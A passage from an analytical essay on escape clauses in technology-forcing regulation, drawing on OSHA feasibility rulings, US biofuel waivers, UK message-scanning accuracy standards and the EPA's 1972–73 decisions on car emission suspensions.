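The judges accepted a rough prediction at the start because these later proceedings could correct it. They reasoned that nobody can be sure a method will work under a technology-forcing rule until companies have tried it. The earlier rules required employers to use only feasible controls, which seemed to mean that no rule could ever be infeasible. The judges answered that a company cannot just assert that controls are infeasible. It has to install them up to the limits of current technical knowledge and its own finances, and OSHA needs real evidence before it can put companies in that position.

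This arrangement answers most of the objections to either test used alone, but it is slow. The court sent OSHA's findings for a number of industries back for more work, and six of those industries were still challenging the new findings before the D.C. Circuit (1991) more than twelve years after OSHA issued the rule. The arrangement also favors large companies, because a small employer may be right that nobody can meet the limit but will rarely have the research budget to prove it.

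A regulator can also create needless trouble by leaving the infeasibility defense out of the rule's text. The court upheld the lead rule partly because OSHA's lawyer assured it that employers could still plead infeasibility. In December 1981 OSHA amended the paragraph to match the decision (OSHA, *Occupational Exposure to Lead*, 1981).

### How far the technology is from use

A technology may be unavailable because nobody has invented it, nobody sells it yet, or the company cannot get it installed before the deadline. Regulators have to specify which of these is enough to trigger the escape clause.

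A "not on sale" test is easy to apply, but it does not suit a technology-forcing mandate. Nobody sells a solution when such a mandate begins, so the test would excuse everyone on the first day. Suppliers may also hold back until they can see a market, as the makers of ant killers did while the government was giving mirex away.

Excusing companies only if the required technology has "not been invented" keeps up the pressure on them but can leave them with a mandate they cannot meet. One working laboratory prototype would end the excuse for the whole industry, even if nobody could buy the device for another five years.

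The *Steelworkers* test falls between these two and ties the question to the deadline. OSHA can rely on technology that companies already use, or on technology that someone has conceived and companies could reasonably refine and distribute in time. It may also order limits that no plant has reached, provided it has substantial evidence that companies working vigorously and in good faith could develop the means to meet them. This suits a mandate meant to get something invented, but the regulator has to predict how research will go and may be wrong.

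Late installation is the safest excuse to allow, because the technology exists and the delay is temporary. The Occupational Safety and Health Act allows temporary variances on this ground. An employer qualifies if it cannot get qualified staff, materials or equipment, or finish the necessary construction, by the date the rule takes effect. A variance generally lasts no more than a year, or about three with renewals. The D.C. Circuit pointed out that a temporary variance hardly helps an entire industry that can never comply.

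Even the excuse of a waiting list needs a condition, because companies can create the list themselves if they all leave their orders until the last year. To prevent this, a drafter can require applicants to show that they placed an order by a stated date.

### Available to whom: the US biofuel waiver

A drafter who writes "available" or "supply" also has to say who must be able to get the required product or technology. Congress did not specify this in the US biofuel law, which requires oil refiners and importers to bring a growing volume of renewable fuel to market each year. Under the law's general waiver, EPA may lower the national volume if it finds "an inadequate domestic supply", or if enforcing the volume would "severely harm the economy or environment" of a state, a region or the whole country.

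By 2014 producers were making far more ethanol than drivers could use, because most American cars had engines designed for gasoline containing no more than 10% ethanol. In 2015 EPA invoked the supply ground for the first time. It interpreted "supply" as fuel that reaches drivers, and it counted anything that limited how much they would buy, such as the number of suitable cars, the number of filling stations selling the right blends, and even the quality of the marketing. On this basis it cut 0.5 billion gallons from the 2016 requirement, which the statute had set at 22.25 billion. It cut another 3.64 billion under a separate waiver linked to cellulosic biofuel, which is made from plant fiber.

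In *Americans for Clean Energy v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2017), the D.C. Circuit struck down the 0.5 billion gallon cut. Judge Brett Kavanaugh's opinion gave the example of a law that requires 10 million gallons. Refiners can obtain that amount, but filling stations can offer only 9 million gallons and drivers will use only 8 million. Under EPA's interpretation, the agency could lower the requirement to 8 million, even though refiners could meet it in full.

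The court held that the relevant supply is what is available to refiners, importers and blenders, because they put renewable fuel into the system. EPA may consider crops, factory capacity, imports and the means of getting fuel to blenders, but not filling stations or demand. Kavanaugh compared low demand to a diet, which does not make the supply of food in the refrigerator inadequate.

The drafting history supported this interpretation. The House had passed a version allowing a waiver for inadequate supply "or distribution capacity", but Congress dropped those words. The court also relied on the program's purpose. Congress set rising volumes to increase demand, but EPA's interpretation let the agency lower them because demand was low.

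EPA reasonably replied that if drivers cannot use the fuel, refiners may pay heavily for credits without any more biofuel going into cars. The court acknowledged "serious concerns" that the program was not working as intended, but left the remedy to Congress. I think the court's interpretation is better for a technology-forcing law, because some refiners own filling stations and could install the pumps themselves. It is less convincing for engines, which refiners do not make. A drafter who wants a lack of somebody else's equipment to count as an excuse should name that equipment in the trigger.

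EPA did not quickly restore the 0.5 billion gallons after losing the case. More than three years later, the challengers were asking the court to make the agency comply, according to the Climate Litigation Database.

EPA returned to the general waiver in December 2024. It had required 1.09 billion credits' worth of cellulosic biofuel for that year, but producers were falling short, so it proposed a cut on the ground of inadequate supply. Most commenters who addressed that ground objected. Some argued that there was plenty of renewable natural gas, which can count as cellulosic biofuel. EPA replied that the gas qualifies only if it comes from suitable materials and powers vehicles, so gas burned for electricity does not count.

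EPA avoided the harder question of whether such gas is part of the "supply" under the general waiver. The final rule of June 2025 instead used the cellulosic waiver, which EPA must apply whenever projected production falls below the requirement. EPA's *Renewable Fuel Standard (RFS) Program* (2025), its response to comments, gives this as the reason it did not need to answer the objections about supply. EPA lowered the requirement to 1.01 billion credits. Some commenters asked it to add the general waiver and cut 90 million more, to cover credits that refiners still owed from 2023. EPA refused because those refiners could buy a special kind of credit to make up the difference.

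### Technical limits only, or cost as well

Leaving cost out of the test spares the regulator from examining company accounts. But companies could do almost anything with unlimited money, so a technical test, applied literally, would excuse almost nobody. Courts may then consider cost without saying so, as New York's highest court did when it found that Cunard could not practicably stop its ships from emitting smoke.

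A test that openly considers cost needs a limit, because nearly every applicant can show that compliance is expensive. For workplace rules, the D.C. Circuit based the limit on harm to the industry as a whole. OSHA must make a reasonable estimate of the cost and show that it probably will not threaten the industry's existence or competitive structure. A rule can pass this test even if it ruins some marginal companies. The court quoted an earlier decision that accepted the collapse of an employer that had lagged behind its competitors in protecting workers. In a 1981 case about cotton dust, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that OSHA did not have to weigh a rule's costs against its benefits.

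An industry-level limit helps with technology-forcing because a company cannot create its own excuse by neglecting to prepare. But it treats an unlucky company as harshly as one that neglected to prepare. The term "competitive structure" is also vague. A regulator can defend a rule that closes two plants out of fifty, but the term is little help if the rule would close twenty.

The biofuel law separates the two kinds of impossibility, with one trigger for missing fuel and another for severe harm. EPA defended its interpretation of "supply" partly by citing the high prices refiners might otherwise pay for credits. The D.C. Circuit replied that Congress would hardly have required severe harm under one trigger while letting EPA waive the requirement for lesser harm under the other. A drafter who wants both grounds should give cost its own trigger and threshold. If that threshold is very high,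 companies will keep arguing cost under the other trigger.

### A number or a judgement

A test that relies on judgement lets a regulator deal with cases that the drafter did not foresee. It also produces disputes like the one over New York's power grid, where neither side can show whether a rise in unpaid bills is "significant". If the test sets a number, companies can tell in advance whether they meet it.

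New York uses numerical limits for age checks on social media. Under its SAFE for Kids Act, a tool may wrongly pass no more than 0.1% of children aged up to 7, 1% of those aged 8 to 13, 2% at ages 14 and 15, 8% at 16 and 15% at 17, according to Biometric Update's *Meta's accuracy minimums confirm that yes, some third-party age checks do work*.

The Act takes effect in January 2027. Biometric Update's *New York age assurance certifications signal shift from rules to results* reports that eight vendors have already met its accuracy requirements. The article argues that such numbers make it harder for platforms to blame noncompliance on ineffective technology. The main advantage of a fixed measure in any escape clause is that, once products have passed a public test, a company cannot credibly claim that none exists.

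Choosing the number still takes judgement, though. A settlement between Meta and a group of US states allows error rates of 3% for ages 13 to 15 and 10% for ages 16 and 17, which is looser than New York's rules for most of these ages but stricter for 17-year-olds. The choice of which results to count matters just as much. New York leaves out inconclusive results, so a tool could in principle stay under the limits by giving an answer only in easy cases. The state partly guards against this by also requiring each platform to offer at least one method that meets a stricter "total accuracy" standard.

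Companies may also be able to influence the figure. Commenters warned EPA in 2025 that refiners could delay buying cellulosic credits in the hope of a waiver, a concern EPA had itself raised when it refused earlier requests. EPA now thought the risk was small, partly because producers had many other potential buyers. A trigger based on production would be much easier to manipulate where a few companies buy the whole output of a new industry.

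### Scanning private messages in the UK

The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 has a condition that looks numerical but depends heavily on judgement. Section 121 lets Ofcom, the communications regulator, order an online service to find and block child sexual abuse material, including in private messages. This most worried WhatsApp and Signal, which use end-to-end encryption so that only the sender and recipient can read a message. WhatsApp threatened to leave the country. In September 2023, shortly before the bill passed, the government tried to reassure the companies by promising to require only "technically feasible" measures, according to The Verge's *UK passes massive online safety bill*.

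The promise left open what the technology must achieve to count as feasible. A program on the sender's phone could check each message before encrypting it, so scanning is possible in a narrow sense. The companies object that this would break their own promise that nobody else sees the message. Ofcom may be unable to use the power for years if "feasible" means without weakening encryption, but could use it much sooner if a program only has to recognize the images. A trigger of this kind should state what the technology must leave intact.

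Parliament gave Ofcom a different test. Ofcom can issue an order only if it considers it "necessary and proportionate", and the order can require only technology that Ofcom or its appointee has accredited as meeting minimum standards of accuracy. Without such technology, Ofcom cannot order a company to scan, but it can order the company to use its "best endeavours" to develop or find some. That suits a technology-forcing law, though it gives WhatsApp and Signal less protection than the 2023 promise seemed to offer.

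The accuracy standards took three years. Ofcom had to advise the government on them before ministers could approve them, according to its *Technology notices consultation*. It consulted in December 2024 and published its advice in May 2026. The UK government published the final standards on September 4 on its page *Minimum standards of accuracy in the detection of terrorism and CSEA content* (2026). "CSEA" stands for child sexual exploitation and abuse. The next step toward an order to scan is to accredit a particular technology.

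Under Ofcom's draft *Minimum Standards of Accuracy in the Detection of Terrorism and CSEA Content* (2026), a technology's developer answers questions and submits evidence. An assessor gives each answer 5 points if the evidence is robust, 1 if it has notable limitations and 0 if it is missing or misleading. The points for each objective become a score out of 100. The technology needs at least 80 on the objective that covers how well it detects the material and at least 40 on every other objective. It also needs at least 60 overall and in each of four areas (technical performance, fairness, robustness and maintainability).

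If the detection objective had four questions, three full marks and a single 1 would give 16 points out of 20, equivalent to the required score of 80. If a second answer also had notable limitations, the score would drop to 60 and the technology would fail. The result can therefore depend on whether the assessor finds one piece of evidence robust or limited. MLex's *UK regulator sets out standards for online child abuse, terrorism detection tools* (2026) reports that Ofcom also decided against mandatory independent testing.

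The draft requires developers to measure how often their technology wrongly flags innocent material, but it sets no maximum. If a messaging app carried a billion innocent messages a day and its scanner wrongly flagged one in a thousand, it would raise a million false alarms every day. A developer could earn full marks for its evidence by documenting this error rate thoroughly, and the assessor would decide whether the results showed that the technology was suitable for use. Ofcom could still refuse to order its use because that would be disproportionate, so the most important judgement may come after accreditation.

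A single numerical limit would have been hard to choose, because an error rate that is tolerable on a small forum could be intolerable on WhatsApp. Ofcom could have set a limit for each size of service, much as New York did for each age group. Companies and their users would then have known in advance roughly what error rate the government considers acceptable.

### The wordings compared

On the four choices, these triggers and the offshore exemption in section 55.7 differ as follows:

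| Wording | Who must be unable to comply | What must be missing | Does cost count? | Number or judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workplace-safety law: "feasible", when OSHA issues a rule | The typical company, in most operations | A method in use, or one that companies could develop by the deadline | Yes, if it threatens the industry's existence or competitive structure | Judgement, backed by substantial evidence |
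| Workplace-safety law: defense after a citation | One company in a particular operation, or the whole industry | Controls that can reach the limit | Yes, for an industry-wide claim | Judgement |
| Workplace-safety law: temporary variance | One employer | Staff, equipment or finished construction by the effective date | Not a listed ground | Judgement |
| US biofuel law: "inadequate domestic supply" | Refiners, importers and blenders as a group | Fuel that they can obtain, whatever drivers will buy | No | Judgement |
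| US biofuel law: "severely harm the economy or environment" | Nobody; the test is harm to a state, a region or the country | Nothing; fuel may be plentiful | Yes, if the harm is severe | Judgement |
| UK Online Safety Act, section 121 | No company has to show this; Ofcom must justify each order | Accredited technology, though Ofcom can still order a company to try to develop it | Only through what Ofcom considers proportionate | Scores based on graded evidence, then judgement |
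| US offshore air rule, section 55.7 | One source | A method that is feasible and safe | No | Judgement |

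## Judging a claim that the technology does not exist

However clearly an escape clause states its conditions, an official still has to decide whether the facts meet them. Most of the evidence comes from companies that want relief, and the official usually has to decide before anyone knows how the research will turn out. EPA faced this problem in 1972, when carmakers asked it to suspend the emission limits that the 1970 Clean Air Act had set for 1975 cars. EPA refused, lost in court, and granted the suspension 11 months after its refusal. Both decisions and the court's judgment survive, so readers can follow the reasoning from the test data to the result.

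### The four conditions

Section 202(b) of the Act required 1975 cars to emit at least 90% less carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons (mostly unburned fuel) than the law allowed for 1970 models. EPA set the resulting limits at 3.4 grams of carbon monoxide and 0.41 grams of hydrocarbons per mile, which a car had to meet for five years or 50,000 miles, whichever came first. A similar cut in nitrogen oxides was due in 1976. A maker could face a fine of up to $10,000 for each car it sold in violation, according to *Analysis of Auto Industry and Consumer Response to Regulations and Technological Change* (Chen, Abeles and colleagues, 2004).

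The Nixon administration had proposed 1980 as the target. *The Making of the Clean Air Act*, by Daniels, Follett and Davis, traces the earlier date to Senator Thomas Eagleton, who thought the work might drag on until 2000 without a firm deadline. The senators also had reason to doubt what the industry told them. In 1969 the Justice Department had sued the four largest carmakers for conspiring to delay emission controls. During a tense meeting with the industry, a technical employee of General Motors (GM) followed a committee lawyer to the restroom and said that GM could build a clean car if Congress told it to.

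Congress still allowed for the possibility that the carmakers were right. Under section 202(b)(5), quoted in the D.C. Circuit's *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), a company could apply for a suspension from January 1972. EPA had to hold a public hearing and decide within 60 days. It could grant the suspension only if it determined that:

- the suspension was essential to the public interest or to public health and welfare;
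- the companies had made "all good faith efforts" to meet the limits;
- the applicant had established that effective technology was not available, or had not been available for long enough to meet the date; and
- a study by the National Academy of Sciences, together with EPA's other information, had not indicated that the technology was available.

The third condition put the burden of proof on the applicant. The fourth gave EPA an opinion from scientists who did not work for the industry, but it was easier to satisfy because an inconclusive study would not block a suspension. Relief could last only one year, so 1976 was the final deadline for meeting the limits, even if the technology was still missing. For the extra year, EPA had to set interim limits as strict as the available technology allowed.

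### The evidence in 1972

Volvo applied in March 1972, followed by the truck maker International Harvester, Ford, Chrysler and GM. EPA also subpoenaed eight other vehicle makers and the companies developing emission controls. Altogether it received data on 500 test cars. The most effective system was the catalytic converter, an exhaust canister coated with platinum or a similar metal that makes the pollutants burn up before they leave the car.

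Only one of the 500 cars, a Chrysler known as car 333, had met both limits, and it passed only if EPA left out some high readings that the agency blamed on engine faults. None of the cars had run the full 50,000 miles.

EPA had some reason not to treat these failures as conclusive. The companies had used different test procedures, had often failed to record the fuel, and had rarely repeated a test that gave an odd result. EPA's staff therefore predicted what each company could achieve by 1975. They started with a car's emissions at 4,000 miles, by which time a new engine has settled down, and multiplied them by a "deterioration factor" to allow for wear:

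50,000-mile emissions = 4,000-mile emissions × deterioration factor

The staff adjusted the figures upward because many companies had tested with lead-free gasoline, while the fuel on sale in 1975 would contain traces of lead, which damages the catalyst. They also raised the figures to allow for differences between prototypes and production cars. They adjusted downward for cars that had cut nitrogen oxides more than the 1975 rules required, since this had raised the other two pollutants. They made a further reduction on the assumption that owners would replace the converter once.

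The result depended heavily on the deterioration factor. For Ford, EPA used 0.80 for hydrocarbons, which meant cars would become cleaner with age. The Academy had used 2.5. For a car that emits 0.30 grams per mile at 4,000 miles, EPA's factor gives 0.24 grams at 50,000 miles, well within the limit of 0.41, while the Academy's gives 0.75, nearly twice the limit.

GM had done little testing of the type of converter EPA preferred. EPA took the emissions of GM cars without converters and calculated what would remain if the cars had converters that worked as well as those tested mainly on Fords.

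EPA Administrator William Ruckelshaus rejected all the applications on May 12, 1972. He concluded that the carmakers could probably comply in time and had not shown that the technology was unavailable. He did not decide whether they had acted in good faith.

The Academy had been less optimistic in its January report. It found that the technology was "not available at this time", but thought the larger companies might succeed if EPA allowed converter replacement, ensured a supply of low-lead gasoline, and judged production cars by their average emissions. EPA had provided for the first two, and Ruckelshaus treated the report as broadly consistent with his decision.

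### Who had to prove what

The four American companies appealed, and the D.C. Circuit ruled in February 1973. GM argued that EPA could count only technology that existed when the companies applied. Judge Harold Leventhal, writing for the court, rejected this because engineers could keep improving their designs for much of the two years before production. Ford's vice president for engineering had testified that it could add proven new technology until November 1973. EPA could therefore rely on a forecast, as long as the forecast had a reasoned basis.

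Leventhal next considered the burden of proof. It fell first on the companies because they held the test data, and they met it by showing that no car had stayed within the limits for 50,000 miles. EPA replied that if it could predict success, the companies had not proved their case. The court agreed in principle, but held that EPA then had to show that its prediction method was reliable. EPA had devised the method and was in the best position to explain it. Otherwise the companies would have had to prove a negative, that nobody could solve the problem in the next two years.

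EPA also argued that the companies had supplied too little evidence for it to reach a finding. The court thought this came close to demanding proof beyond a reasonable doubt. The companies had submitted all their data, and EPA had not specifically asked for more. They only had to show that their claim was more likely true than not, the usual standard in civil cases.

EPA's forecast failed this test. The agency had not explained why Ford's cars would become cleaner, or why converters would work as well on GM's engines as on Ford's. It had assumed that ordinary drivers would pay for maintenance that served only to reduce pollution. Its prediction for the three largest companies rested on one Ford, one Chrysler and one hypothetical GM car. It had also given no margin of error, although the Academy put the uncertainty in the companies' data alone at 20% to 30%. With an error of 30%, a car predicted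 to emit 0.35 grams of hydrocarbons could emit 0.455 and fail.

The companies did not get their suspension immediately. Ruckelshaus had not yet decided whether a suspension would serve the public interest or whether the companies had acted in good faith. The court gave him 60 days to consider all four conditions and told him to allow some cross-examination of witnesses.

### A wrong refusal and a wrong grant

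The court put this burden on EPA partly because of the consequences of each kind of mistake. George Allen, an EPA enforcement official, had argued during the hearings that wrongly refusing a suspension was safer than wrongly granting one. If EPA refused and nobody could meet the limits in 1975, the companies could apply again and EPA could relax the limits. If EPA granted a suspension and the technology turned out to work, it would be too late to restore the limits, because companies would have planned around the suspension.

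The court thought that relaxing the limits at the last minute would do serious harm. Ford appeared to be ahead of GM. If Ford prepared to meet the limits and GM failed, the government would not shut down GM, because about one American job in seven depended on car production. It would relax the limits instead, and Ford would be worse off because it had already paid for equipment that made its cars more expensive and less pleasant to drive.

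On the other side, the Academy expected a one-year suspension to have only a small effect on total emissions, since the 1974 rules already required large cuts. Refusing the suspension might even make the air dirtier if buyers disliked the new models and kept their old cars. The court concluded that wrongly refusing the suspension carried the greater risk.

The effect on the amount of proof needed can be worked out. Let *p* be the probability that the industry can comply, *R* the cost of a wrong refusal and *G* the cost of a wrong grant. Refusing is the better choice when the expected cost of a wrong grant is higher:

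*p* × *G* > (1 − *p*) × *R*, which means *p* > *R* / (*R* + *G*)

If a wrong refusal and a wrong grant do equal harm, EPA should refuse whenever compliance is more likely than not. If a wrong refusal does four times as much harm, EPA should refuse only if it is more than 80% sure that companies can comply. If Allen was right and a wrong refusal does only a quarter as much harm as a wrong grant, EPA should refuse if it is more than 20% sure.

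The court's point about Ford is its best answer to Allen. A company that expects the government to rescue the slowest competitor has a reason not to be the first to invest. But the court probably understated *G*. It counted the extra pollution from a one-year delay but not the effect on companies' future effort if they learned that poor test results could win them more time, as in Yao's model of strategic delay. It also wrongly assumed that the 1976 date would hold.

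The companies' test data were also weak evidence because a company that backed an inferior system could report genuine failures even if a better system might have worked. GM had concentrated on an inferior type of catalyst, so its results were little evidence of what it could have done with the better one. The good-faith condition might catch a company that chose badly on purpose, but it would not help EPA judge what the technology could do.

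Chief Judge David Bazelon agreed that EPA had to reconsider, but he did not think judges should examine deterioration factors, which he admitted he did not understand well enough to assess. He would have required EPA to let the companies challenge its method before it decided, even if this took another 30 days. That would have been better for EPA too, since its staff could have corrected the method before a court reviewed it.

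Bazelon also wanted to treat the public interest as a separate ground for suspension, instead of using it to decide how much proof of "available technology" to require. His approach makes the decision clearer to later readers, because if an official mixes the public interest with availability, a finding that technology is "unavailable" may mean only that relying on it would be risky.

### The second decision

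EPA began new hearings in March 1973. Its staff sent the companies a proposed method on March 9, met their engineers on March 17 and then changed several features the companies had disputed. The evidence had also improved, because six cars from GM's latest test fleet had now completed 50,000 miles. At that point, three met the 1975 limits and two came close.

In his decision of April 11, 1973, printed in the U.S. Senate's *Decision of the Administrator of the Environmental Protection Agency Regarding Suspension* (1973), Ruckelshaus divided "available" into three questions. He asked whether enough models could pass the official tests to meet basic demand for new cars, whether factories could produce them in sufficient numbers, and whether the controls would keep working after the cars were sold.

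For the first question, the staff stopped relying on each company's best car and instead assessed each family of engines separately, using the best systems for that family. They ran a quarter of a million calculations to allow for variation between cars and tests, and counted an engine family as meeting the limits only if they were 95% confident that it would. By this test, GM could meet the limits with at least 93% of its sales, Ford with 55%, American Motors and International Harvester with 26%, and Chrysler with none. The industry total was at least 66%, which Ruckelshaus considered too low to satisfy basic demand.

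The 95% standard was Ruckelshaus's interpretation of the court's demand for reliable predictions. By the formula above, an official who wanted to be 95% sure before refusing relief would have to believe that a wrong refusal did 19 times as much harm as a wrong grant. The court had said only that a wrong refusal did more harm. A lower standard would have produced a larger share of successful models, and Ruckelshaus said that better results were likely.

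Ruckelshaus granted the suspension mainly because of concerns about mass production. The industry would need more than ten million converters in the first year, and neither carmakers nor catalyst makers had made them on that scale. GM warned of breakdowns on its production lines. He said he might have discounted such warnings if only carmakers had given them. But Walker Manufacturing, which made converter parts, gave the same warning in strong terms, and the chemical company W. R. Grace gave a milder one. Both would have lost business if EPA delayed the limits, so he gave their testimony more weight.

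The Academy's February 1973 report made this harder to justify. The Academy now concluded that cars with catalysts would pass the official tests and that companies could produce enough of them, though it doubted that all of them would perform as well on the road. That might have been enough to rule out a suspension under the fourth condition. Ruckelshaus replied that the Academy had not considered the risks the court told him to weigh, and that some models might still fail. He also pointed out that most of its committee thought a one-year delay "prudent", which supports the public-interest condition better than the claim that the technology was unavailable.

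The good-faith condition was even harder to judge. Chrysler had spent between a sixth and a tenth as much on emission control as Ford or GM. Engelhard, whose catalysts had performed best in Chrysler's tests, said it had lost Chrysler's business partly because of its testimony to EPA in 1972. Chrysler had given the contract to Universal Oil Products, although it had never tested that company's version of the chosen type of catalyst in a car. Price was a dominant reason, although the difference was about $5 a car.

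Ruckelshaus found that Chrysler had sacrificed some technical progress to save money, but he concluded "with serious reservations" that it had acted in good faith. He decided this way because the opposite finding could close the company in 1975 and put its employees out of work. The good-faith condition was therefore least useful against the company with the weakest claim to good faith, because EPA was unwilling to impose this penalty on a large employer.

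The interim limits kept much of the pressure on manufacturers. Outside California, 1975 cars could emit 1.5 grams of hydrocarbons and 15 grams of carbon monoxide per mile, about half what the 1974 rules allowed. Ruckelshaus thought most models could meet these limits without converters. In California, which bought about a tenth of the country's new cars, he set limits of 0.9 and 9.0 grams, which he expected to require a converter on every car. The California limits gave every manufacturer some experience producing cars with converters, whereas a single national limit of intermediate strictness would have forced converters mainly on the companies furthest behind.

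The delay still had drawbacks, even with the interim limits. EPA's staff expected it to have no measurable effect on carbon monoxide in 7 of the 25 regions with the most serious problems, which implies a measurable effect in the other 18. White (1973) wrote in *The auto pollution muddle* that all parties promptly condemned the compromise.

### How one year became several

The 1976 date did not last. After the 1973 suspension, Congress and EPA changed the schedule repeatedly:

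| When | Who acted | Effect on the original limits |
|---|---|---|
| April 1973 | EPA, under section 202(b)(5) | Both limits moved from 1975 to 1976 |
| 1974 | Congress | Both moved to 1977, with another one-year suspension available |
| March 1975 | EPA, under the 1974 law | Both moved to 1978 |
| 1977 | Congress | Hydrocarbons moved to 1980, carbon monoxide to 1981 |
| 1981 and 1982 models | EPA, model by model | Carbon monoxide limit raised to as much as 7.0 grams for about a third of gasoline cars |

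The 1974 change came during the energy crisis. Russell Train, Ruckelshaus's successor, had asked Congress for power to extend the car limits where enforcing them would mean severe gasoline rationing, according to the Environmental Law Reporter (1974).

Train's own decision to suspend the standards in 1975 had little to do with missing technology. Converters were already on the road, but tests suggested that they produced a mist of sulfuric acid. Some evidence suggested that the amounts were too small to harm anyone, but witnesses at EPA's hearings raised doubts. According to a White House memo, people inside EPA, environmentalists and companies that favored converters all challenged the decision. The original clause dealt with whether the technology existed, and it gave little guidance on what to do if existing technology might create a new hazard.

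The hydrocarbon limit took effect with 1980 models, five years late. The carbon monoxide limit followed in 1981, but Chen and colleagues report that EPA could waive it for individual models until 1982, so 1983 was the first year it applied to every new car. The original limit for nitrogen oxides, due in 1976, did not return until the 1990s.

These delays weaken the court's argument that a one-year suspension would strengthen the final deadline. But the court's decision did not necessarily cause them, since the energy crisis and the sulfuric acid scare would probably have created pressure to extend the deadline anyway.

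### Whether the clause slowed the technology

The converter itself arrived on time, and most manufacturers used one on their 1975 cars, even though Ruckelshaus had expected most cars outside California to do without. One likely reason is that the refusal in 1972 came before the companies had to commit themselves. By April 1973 they had ordered tools and begun building plants so they could put converters on every 1975 car. A suspension in May 1972 would have removed much of the reason to do so. So the forecast, though wrong, may have advanced the technology more than a cautious decision would have.

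Gerard and Lave compared the converter with the airbag, which the Department of Transportation tried to force on the same companies at about the same time. Airbags did not become compulsory for nearly 20 years. Gerard and Lave attributed the difference to how the government carried out each mandate, not to cost or complexity. Lee, Hounshell and Veloso (2007) summarize an earlier version of the argument in *Innovation and Technology Policy*. The safety agency could postpone its own deadline, while EPA needed an act of Congress for any long delay, so carmakers had less to gain from resisting EPA.

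On this view, the one-year limit on relief was one of the clause's best features. Lee and colleagues object that Gerard and Lave treat the technology as a "black box" and ignore how carmakers and their suppliers had to develop it together. They also cite patent evidence that the emission rules increased innovation, but this supports the mandate rather than the escape clause in particular. The limit applied only to EPA, and Congress granted more time in 1974 and again in 1977.

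The clause also had an unplanned benefit. The settlement of the 1969 lawsuit barred the carmakers from sharing research on emission controls. Vinsel argues in *Establishing the State of the Art* that, as a result, nobody knew what current technology could do. To decide the requests for suspension, EPA had to collect the companies' results, question their engineers and compare their systems, none of which a simple extension by Congress would have required. Between 1972 and 1975 the hearings on these requests established the state of the art for regulators, suppliers and the companies themselves.

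The short timetable favored equipment that companies could add to existing engines. Honda had developed an engine that met the 1975 limits easily without a converter, but Ruckelshaus estimated that other manufacturers would need well over five years to switch to it. He thought that large numbers of 1975 cars could probably have met the limits if the American companies had begun work on such engines early in 1971, though he admitted that this was easier to see in hindsight. Johnson (2016), in *Environmental regulation and technological development in the U.S. auto industry*, describes how engineers continued development in the 1980s and 1990s by using computers to control combustion more precisely, and concludes that carmakers probably would not have started work on emissions without regulation.

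### Questions to ask of any claim

An official who receives a claim of this kind can use the carmakers' case as a guide to what to ask.

1. *Who or what cannot comply?* International Harvester's light trucks could not meet the limits because engines built to haul heavy loads produce hotter exhaust. EPA refused relief because other companies could supply enough cars. The D.C. Circuit instead removed every manufacturer's light trucks from the limits for cars, since relief for one company would have let it undersell its competitors. A separate limit for an unusual product may be fairer than a suspension for everyone.

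2. *Did the applicant test the best system available?* If not, the official should ask why, and should look for results from competitors and suppliers. A failed test of a poor design shows very little about the technology.

3. *At which stage is failure likely?* A product may pass its tests and still be impossible to make in large numbers by the deadline. A production problem may justify a partial start, as in California, where a missing invention would not.

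4. *Which assumption does the forecast depend on most?* The official should change it and see whether the answer changes too. With Ford's cars, the deterioration factor alone could turn a pass into a failure. The forecast should lean neither toward the mandate nor toward the applicant, a principle that judges later applied to EPA's biofuel forecasts.

5. *What did the applicant say when it was not asking for relief?* Minutes, orders and budgets can be more revealing than testimony. Chrysler's internal minutes from 1972 predicted that converters would not increase fuel use, while its witnesses put the increase at 3%. Chrysler said that later studies explained the difference, and the official has to be able to check such an explanation.

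6. *How sure does the official need to be?* The answer depends on the cost of each mistake, including the cost to a company that has already invested. The official should settle the standard before seeing the results and publish the reasons for it.

7. *Would the authority really enforce a refusal?* If the only penalty would close a major employer, the official needs a smaller one that the authority would be willing to impose.

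## Setting the size, length and price of the relief

Ruckelshaus only had to choose the interim limits when he granted the carmakers' suspension in 1973, because the statute had already limited it to one year. Other clauses leave more to decide, including how far the requirement should fall and whether companies should pay for the relief. The US cellulosic biofuel mandate shows how these decisions affect one another. Congress wrote rules on size, length and price, and EPA has cut the requirement for every year from 2010 to 2025 except 2023.

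### The mandate and its credits

Cellulosic biofuel comes from switchgrass, farm waste and similar material. Nobody produced the fuel on a commercial scale when Congress created the mandate in 2007, but the statute required 100 million gallons in 2010 and 16 billion in 2022. Since 2023 EPA has set the yearly quantities itself, in coordination with the Departments of Energy and Agriculture.

Refiners and importers must meet the mandate, although other companies make most of the biofuel. EPA converts the national quantity into a percentage, and each refiner applies it to the gasoline and diesel it produces. For 2024 the final percentage was 0.59%, so a refiner that produced a billion gallons needed 5.9 million gallons of cellulosic biofuel.

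Refiners use tradable credits called renewable identification numbers, or RINs, to prove that they have complied. A producer creates one RIN for each gallon of ethanol or the equivalent amount of another biofuel. Once someone blends the fuel into gasoline or diesel, the owner can sell the RIN separately, so a refiner can comply without handling biofuel. A RIN is valid for the year the producer created it and the next year, but a refiner can meet only 20% of its obligation with the previous year's RINs. A refiner that falls short can carry the deficit into the next year, when it must make up the deficit and meet that year's obligation in full.

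Congress set separate quantities for cellulosic biofuel, for a wider category called advanced biofuel, and for all renewable fuel. A cellulosic RIN counts toward all three, which makes it more valuable than a RIN for corn ethanol.

### Cutting the requirement to the forecast

EPA has discretion over the general waiver, which the D.C. Circuit limited in 2017, but much less over the separate waiver for cellulosic biofuel. If EPA projects that producers will make less of the fuel than the law requires, it "shall reduce" the requirement to the "projected volume available", so the forecast determines both whether refiners get relief and how much. Refiners do not have to apply, show that they tried to comply, or prove hardship.

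The table gives quantities in millions of RINs. The original requirement is the one the statute set through 2022 and the one EPA set from 2023.

| Year | Original requirement | Requirement after waiver | Produced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 100 | 6.5 | 0 |
| 2011 | 250 | 6.0 (EPA later rescinded it) | 0 |
| 2012 | 500 | 10.5 (a court struck it down) | 0.02 |
| 2013 | 1,000 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 2014 | 1,750 | 33 | 33 |
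| 2015 | 3,000 | 123 | 140 |
| 2016 | 4,250 | 230 | 191 |
| 2017 | 5,500 | 311 | 252 |
| 2018 | 7,000 | 288 | 315 |
| 2019 | 8,500 | 418 | 413 |
| 2020 | 10,500 | 510 | 506 |
| 2021 | 13,500 | 560 | 568 |
| 2022 | 16,000 | 630 | 669 |
| 2023 | 840 | 840 (no waiver) | 774 |
| 2024 | 1,090 | 1,010 | 1,013 |
| 2025 | 1,380 | 1,210 | about 1,210 |

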